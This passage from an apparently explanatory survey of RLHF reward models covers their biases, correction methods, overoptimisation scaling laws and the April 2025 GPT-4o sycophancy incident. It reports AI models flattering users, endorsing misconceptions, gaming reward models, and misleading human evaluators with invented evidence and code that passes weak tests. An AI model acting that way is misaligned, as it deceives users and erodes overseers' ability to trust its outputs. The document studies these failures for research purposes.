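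The next test compared plain answers ("The answer is...") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). A reward model that is accurate on a subject should rank a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

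InstructGPT had the opposite problem. It sometimes responded to a simple question by saying that there was no single answer and listing several, even when one was fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what the model knows, and the reward model had learned to reward it too. Reward models can therefore favour too much hedging or too little, depending on what developers ask labellers to reward.

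The position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions also mattered. Moving it produced deviations of 2% to 28%, and the older model strongly favoured the last option.

The researchers also checked whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. For each response y to a prompt x, they measured how probable the text is under language model m, compared with a panel of other models:

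$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median}(s_{\text{others}}), \qquad s_m = \frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

A high value for Llama means the response reads more like Llama's writing than the other models' writing. Across 4,800 responses and ten language models, the absolute correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model had absolute correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why reward models work better with policies of the same lineage.

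### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model is expensive, so several methods adjust the scores of an existing one. The simplest is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for each character. A more flexible method uses regression to estimate how the score varies with length and subtracts that estimate.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared both with their own method. They measured five features of 500 test examples: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then found the neurons in the reward model, less than 2% of the total, whose activity varied most closely with each feature, and fixed them at their median values. This is meant to show how the scores of two responses would compare if the responses did not differ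 in these features.

The table shows the accuracy of one of their reward models on RM-Bench, where either the right or the wrong answer can have the more elaborate style.

| Correction | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
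| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

A reward model that ignored style would have similar accuracy in the first three columns. The regression turns a bias towards elaborate answers into a bias against them, while the length penalty only narrows the gap. Fixing the neurons avoids the loss in the first column, but mainly because it changes very little. On a second reward model, fixing the neurons raised accuracy in the hardest column by only 2 points.

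The method looked better when the researchers used the corrected reward models to label training data for DPO. A Llama model trained with labels from the reward model with fixed neurons won 51.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 49.7% without any correction and 46.9% with a length penalty. Adjusting the win rates for length reverses the order of the two corrections, with 44.0% for the penalty and 39.5% for fixed neurons. Which correction is better therefore depends partly on whether the extra length is worth having, and this can't be determined from the automatic judge's ratings in this test.

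Fein and colleagues instead remove a direction from the reward model's internal activity. They take the hidden states of responses with a feature, such as hedging, and of matching responses without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then replace each hidden state h with

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

which has no component along p. Since the score is w·h + b, the correction changes it by −(p·h)(w·p). A response that strongly shows the feature therefore changes most, and nothing changes if the output layer gives the direction no weight.

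This reduced the length, hedging and position biases with little loss of accuracy. The older model's correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and did not change after the hedging correction. The benefit for choosing good answers was small. When the five reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

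Removing a direction can also remove useful information. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether a reward model preferred higher confidence on the questions it got right. For one Skywork model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferring higher confidence and being right from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, and only a half-strength correction avoided this drop.

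All these methods need someone to choose in advance which bias to correct. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates part of that choice. It prepares a correction to the output layer for each feature on a list. Given a new set of responses, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each correction would change the scores. It then applies the highest-ranked corrections, without using data on which responses people preferred.

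Combining several corrections raised the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, 18.0 on a test built from Chatbot Arena votes and 6.9 on a third benchmark. These tests concentrate on cases where superficial features mislead, so the gains on ordinary comparisons are probably smaller. Policies that the researchers trained with a corrected reward model produced less padding and flattery at about the same quality, as rated by another language model.

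### When one bias replaces another

A correction to the reward can work as intended and still make the policy worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and a Skywork reward model. In some runs, they subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
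|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, general knowledge questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. The likely mechanism is that the penalty adds to the reward model's tendency to score expressions of doubt lower. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, so dropping it avoids a loss of 0.7 points at the strongest penalty and also raises the reward model's score. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

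Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". They prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish it from a real improvement, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. The proof constructs four starting policies for the same corrected reward model. Every measurement on the fixed responses is identical for all four, but the policies go on to write different text. One improves without acquiring a new bias, another improves but acquires one, a third acquires one without improving, and the last gets worse.

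The regression method for length cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when researchers pooled the responses to all prompts in a chat collection. But within individual prompts, all four of the newer reward models ended up favouring shorter responses, and three had a stronger length bias than before. The pooled correlation is therefore misleading for best-of-N, which chooses among responses to the same prompt.

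None of the 30 published corrections that the team surveyed had enough evidence to rule out substitution. For twelve of them, the papers reported better results from a policy or from best-of-N but did not track the other biases that could have grown. Five made true quality worse in at least one setting. One of these was the team's own method of removing a direction, which failed with one reward model in five. *BiasReducer* tracked flattery and padding in trained policies, which is more than most papers did, but its judge did not rate confidence, the feature that shifted here.

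The researchers recommend using the corrected reward model in best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies. Developers should then measure length, confidence, flattery and correctness together. This test can still miss a bias that nobody thought to measure.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than give accurate answers or good advice. To test for a simple form of it, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly, added a user's suggested answer to the prompt, and checked how often the reward model favoured that answer.

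| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen), 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork (Llama), 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork (Qwen), 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ideally, agreement would be 0% with wrong suggestions and 100% with right ones, since agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer. Removing a direction did not help here, because whenever it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or did other damage. The reward models apparently represent the two kinds of agreement in much the same way.

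The bias could come from the labels. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for it in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two responses differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of labellers' choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors, but labellers also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points.

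The same team wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions the false response scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging responses to someone else's false belief, without internet access, so their errors show that the responses persuaded them rather than flattered them. The test was deliberately difficult, since the researchers had picked each false response as the highest-scoring of 4,096 according to a reward model.

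During reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model, the policy gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model, however, reduced some forms of sycophancy. Sycophancy fell further when the conversation being scored included a request for truthful answers, which suggests that the reward model could detect sycophancy but gave it too little weight.

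Later work has weakened the idea that labellers simply like agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta separated cases where agreement is appropriate from cases where the user needs correcting. They used a language model to grade responses in three collections of human comparisons. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

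| Dataset | All claims by users | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. Labellers on Community Alignment, a project that recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, slightly preferred answers that agreed less with invalid moral claims. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who judge answers to their own questions, strongly preferred answers that agreed more with such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on who judges and what the task asks of them. They recommend checking and rebalancing the data for claims that call for correction.

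Even reasonable labels could produce a sycophantic reward model. If most users in the data are right, agreement predicts preference, and the network may learn to reward agreement in general. A weak preference for agreement can also have a large effect. The preferred response in Anthropic's data was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. A reward model that attributed all of this imbalance to agreement would give it a score gap of ln(35.5/24.9), or 0.35. At β = 0.05, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the more agreeable response by more than 1,000.

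Preference training may not be where most sycophancy starts, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. Their three benchmarks test whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, echoes users' opinions, and protects users' self-image. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one family, a later stage that included reinforcement learning with automatic checks raised the rate of echoing opinions from 82% to 94%, far more than preference training had.

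This is good evidence about where sycophancy arises in these models, but weaker evidence about reward models. All three families were trained with DPO or a related method, so none optimised a policy against a separate learned score. If earlier chatbots wrote some of the demonstrations, fine-tuning could also have passed on sycophancy that those chatbots had acquired from human feedback. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, but pointed out that training with a reward model that strongly penalised it should have removed it.

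### Answers that evaluators cannot check

Labellers can also approve a wrong answer because they can't find the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes such errors harder to find. In one task, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The reward model was trained either on judgments of such arguments or on general Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which were chosen to imitate how people check code. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

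RLHF raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people mistook the wrong output for a correct one much more often:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
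| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. In one case, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

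In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems. In the story task, the reward models never received the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The policy received so little of it that 86% to 88% of questions were impossible to answer. When they reran the original set-up, the policy learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

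Chandna and colleagues repeated training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues responded that those judges had other help in checking an argument.

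The challenge does not change the finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models. But the story experiments now look like evidence about what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model is given the facts, which is much narrower than a finding about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is less affected, since the set-up cut off only about a third of the problems, but its reward came from two simple tests instead of a learned model. Repeating the human study with the corrected training would settle much of the dispute, but Chandna and colleagues did not do this.

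When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. The remedy for this kind of error is therefore to help people judge better, by giving them more time, access to the source material, or tools for checking. Subtracting a feature from the score does not fix it, because that does not separate true statistics from invented ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

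The best-known case of sycophancy in a widely used product involved user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had noticed the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

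The update added users' ratings as a reward. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so the share of the sycophancy due to the ratings is unknown.

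A rating records how a person feels about one response, often before they can know whether its advice was good. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between responses and how much they used the model. Such a test is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to win approval, because it measures approval again. The other standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

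OpenAI called that the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users' ratings are good.

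## What happens when a language model is optimised hard against the score?

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy before the reward model's scores became useless. They used PPO to train a range of summarisation policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the Reddit users' own. Under a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, they improved less than the reward model predicted and then got worse, until its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

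The published examples come from a policy about 250 nats from its starting point. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent followed almost the same template, with the same misspellings, a string of question marks and a closing plea for help. The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but the policy had evidently learned one pattern that the reward model scored highly whatever the subject.

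Optimising a language model hard against the score leads to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### A three-response example

Three possible responses to a prompt are enough to reproduce the curve.

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Reward model's score |
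|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model correctly puts A well above B, but it places C, the worst response, just above A. A test on pairs of different responses drawn from the starting policy would hardly reveal this mistake, because 92% of those pairs consist of A and B, which the reward model ranks correctly.

The next table applies the exp(score/β) rule for the ideal policy. A smaller β means harder optimisation.

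| β | A | B | C | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.617 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At first the policy mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. Once B has almost disappeared, the remaining choice is between A and C, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order. Their scores differ by only 0.02, so the error has little effect until β is very small. At β = 0.005, nearly every pair of different responses consists of A and C, so a reward model that was 92% accurate at the start now gets almost every pair wrong. The average score rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

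A mistake in the score does not always cause a decline in quality. If the reward model scored C at 0.61 instead of 0.64, it would still overrate C badly, but A would have the top score and average quality would rise all the way to 0.9. Wahi (2026) makes the same point in general terms in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* and lists four patterns identified in earlier work: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

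### The first measurements

Tracing the curve precisely with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the judges with a gold reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). This was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT study. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-N or PPO and measured the results with the gold model. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

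They found that simple formulas describe the gain in gold score if distance from the starting policy is measured as d, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that rise.

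Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| Method | Distance at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | a/b |
| PPO | exp(a/b − 1) | b·exp(a/b − 1) | exp(a/b) |

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N. Quality then peaks at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain is 1.25 at that point and falls to zero at 25 nats, four times the divergence at the peak. For PPO, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

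Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, and the formula predicted the outcome well. The PPO formula is less secure. It can't be right very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models did better, mainly because b was smaller. For PPO, the same coefficient a worked for reward models of every size. In the best-of-N example, halving b would double the peak gain and move the peak from 6.25 to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. With a good enough reward model, best-of-N would therefore never reach the point in practice where the gain starts to fall.

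More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of all sizes were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same data did not improve it.

The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although a more capable policy might have been expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level. The researchers tried only these two sizes, however, and they warn that much stronger models might deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their formulas would not predict.

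### What the KL penalty does

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A run with a penalty followed the same gold-score curve as a run without one but stopped earlier, so ending training sooner would have given the same gold score. The penalty raised only the proxy score at a given distance. The researchers caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

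If it holds, changing the penalty's weight β moves the policy along the curve but does not improve the curve itself, as in the three-response example. The right β depends on where quality peaks, which we cannot tell from the reward model's own score.

PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did for the same gain, as in the 2020 study. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although PPO eventually reached a higher peak.

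### Does the decline need a separate reward model?

DPO has no separate score to exploit, but it still overoptimises. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones. As the permitted divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak constraint, policies often peaked after seeing a quarter of the data. The decline was greatest for the smallest model, and correcting for length did not prevent it.

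Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d. The rise and fall in win rates is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

Replacing the numeric score with a written verdict does not prevent the decline either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a policy on a language model's choices between pairs of stories, then had a larger gold model rate the policy's stories on an Elo scale. One judge, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering, agreed with the gold model on 83% of a fixed set of comparisons. Even so, the rating of the policy trained with this judge climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by the end of the run. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time.

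### Noise and unfamiliar text

Random error in the scores might seem enough to explain the decline. It does explain why quality rises more slowly than the score. Suppose each score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z. Responses with very high scores tend to be good, but they also tend to be lucky, so picking them selects partly for quality and partly for error. This is called regressional Goodhart. If both quantities follow normal distributions and the error averages zero, the expected quality of a response with score s is

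$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

where μ is the average quality. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better, and one that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better. More noise makes the fraction smaller but never negative, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Noise of this kind can waste much of the optimisation but cannot make quality fall.

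The result depends on large errors being very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly, except that a glitch gives one response in a thousand an enormous score regardless of its quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the top 5% of responses by score are on average about 2.0 points better than the mean, and the top 1% about 2.4. But the top 0.1% consists entirely of glitches, so its average quality is no better than the starting policy's.

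Errors that are independent of quality can therefore produce a decline, but when a developer keeps only the responses above some score, they cannot push average quality below where it started, because a better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above the threshold. The garbled Reddit summaries were surely worse than the supervised model's, which suggests that the reward model's errors were not independent of quality and that it scored a particular kind of bad text too highly.

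Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found little sign of them. They searched for token strings with extreme scores, but the best one they found was useless to a policy, because writing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.03 while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence. Light-tailed scores make it likely that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it.

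Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to extremal Goodhart, in which the score fails on text unlike the reward model's training data. A learned preference for length, for instance, can lead to answers longer than any in that data, when the extra length no longer improves them. On this account, the noise slows the initial rise and so affects a, while b reflects how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar text.

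### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They imagine a large collection of responses whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that no method can gain more than

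$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines two limits. First, even with perfect knowledge of quality, a policy that stays within K nats of its starting point cannot gain more than σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than find the best relevant response among those 2M. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 log n) above average, which is why the bound depends on the logarithm of M.

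The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and scores can come within a constant factor of this limit. A developer should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because optimising beyond that point brings no benefit and risks a decline.

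Ignoring p and the other constants, the table shows what more data buys when the comparisons are the limiting factor.

| Comparisons | Logarithm, and so the useful KL budget in nats | Achievable gain, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 1.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1.41 |

Increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, raises the achievable gain by only 29% and the KL budget worth using by 4.6 nats. The increase matters more if p is small. With 1% of responses relevant to each prompt, the full formula gives a 58% rise in the gain.

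The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For every proxy, they found the value of N, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score. The square root of log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in these peaks, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels, while the square root of M explained at most 80%. But for the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the data strongly support very slow growth but only weakly support the square root.

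The test also confounds the number of comparisons with the variety of prompts, because the researchers enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The theory assumes that learning the quality of one response gives no information about similar ones, but real reward models work because they generalise. The close fit is therefore encouraging but somewhat surprising, and it may not extend to other kinds of data. Nobody has yet tested the rule with human judges or with a policy in training.

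The proof predicts that quality levels off, rather than declines, once the data run out. Its ideal reward model gives an average score to any response it has no information about, so optimisation does not push the policy towards unfamiliar text. Real reward models sometimes give unfamiliar text very high scores, and most defences are designed to correct this.

### Gold models are not people

People judged the overoptimised summaries in 2020, but language models did the judging in all the later experiments. This makes it practical to plot precise curves. But Gao and colleagues point out that a gold model only measures how far the proxy departs from the labels, so it misses any difference between the labels and what people want. If labellers approve a persuasive falsehood, a gold model trained on their choices will probably give it a high score too.

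The gold model may also share the proxy's mistakes, since both are language models and often belong to the same family. Its score could then keep rising after people would have noticed a decline in quality. As a learned model, it can also fail on strange text. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79% of votes on stories written by people. They stress that this does not show that it is reliable on stories written by a heavily optimised policy.

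Other simplifications make the results look worse than they might be in practice. Most of the proxies were far smaller than the reward models that large developers use, and many runs had little or no KL penalty. The decline itself is well supported, because people saw it directly, but the number of nats at which it starts in a simulation is a poor guide to where it would start in a real training run.

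### Fresh comparisons

The most direct defence is to repeat the labelling and retraining, so that labellers see the text that the old reward model overrated. In the three-response example, if the policy often wrote C, labellers would soon choose A over C in many comparisons.

Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. If developers cover a distance d in k equal rounds, and a and b stay the same in each, the total gain is

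$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Fresh data therefore adds b·d·log k. Two rounds instead of one add 0.69bd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29bd.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the experiment run for four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward model had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied comparisons on 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at large distances, though a little overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

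The best approach was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from the supervised model every time. Part of the benefit came from having more data. But reward models trained only on the newest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, still did much better than the first reward model, so labelling the policy's current outputs helps too.

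Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly because that policy had already overoptimised, and its responses had become too uniform for later training to repair. In the third and fourth rounds, its average gold score never rose above zero. The calculation by Gao and colleagues also assumes that each round continues from the last, but in short steps that stop before much damage occurs. Developers who want to keep the earlier progress therefore need to stop each round early.

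This is the best-supported defence, though the evidence comes from very small models and a simulated labeller. It is also the most expensive, because every round needs new human judgments.

### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. Different networks may make different mistakes on unfamiliar text, so when one overrates a response, the others may not. Suppose a second reward model scores A at 0.60 and C at 0.59. Averaging its scores with the first model's gives 0.61 for A and 0.615 for C, so the bad response still scores higher. Taking the lower of the two scores instead gives 0.60 for A and 0.59 for C, which puts the good response ahead. Under this pessimistic rule, a response gets a high score only if every reward model scores it highly. Neither rule helps if all the models overrate C.

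*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that cautious rules of this kind substantially reduced overoptimisation in earlier experiments, particularly when labels were noisy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that ensembles reduce the problem but do not remove it.

Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds in three ways: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights to make a single network. With the smallest reward models, averaging the scores was no better than using the latest reward model alone. Averaging the weights did about as well and takes less compute, because only one network has to run during training. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked markedly better, and by the fourth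 round they came close to the results of retraining on all the data. However, these reward models had learned from different policies' responses, so the results may not carry over to an ensemble trained on a single dataset.

Pessimism can teach the policy to avoid an excellent but unusual response, because at least one reward model may give it a low score.

### Warning signs and limits on the score

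Another approach is to look for signs of overoptimisation inside the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In a comparison of 16 responses per prompt, the policy's hidden states differed clearly between overoptimised and normal responses. The paper's method passes information from the hidden states to the reward model during training. The comparison is weak evidence that the same signal would reveal other exploits.

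Developers can also cap the score, so that no response can earn an extreme reward. Kwa and colleagues show that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, in which a few extremely high scores dominate the average. The cap has to apply to each response, because a policy can reach a cap on its average score through rare, extreme exploits while its other responses get no better. This result is theoretical, and the two reward models they examined showed little sign of heavy tails. A cap also does nothing about a bad response that scores slightly too high. In the three-response example, quality still falls to 0.4 even though every score lies between 0 and 1.

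## When do other sources of reward work better than a learned score?

A numeric reward model takes little compute to run, but training it requires tens of thousands of human comparisons, its scores come without explanations, and it becomes unreliable under heavy optimisation. Each alternative below addresses at least one of these weaknesses.

| Source of reward | What developers supply | What training receives |
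|---|---|---|
| Labels from a language model | A prompt that explains how to judge | Comparisons for a reward model or for DPO |
| Written feedback | People's comments on responses | Improved responses to imitate |
| Automatic check | A known answer or a set of tests | Usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail |
| Rubric | A list of criteria and a language model to apply them | The share of the criteria that the response meets |
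| Generative reward model | A language model, usually trained on comparisons | A written verdict, which may need converting into a number |

### Labels from language models

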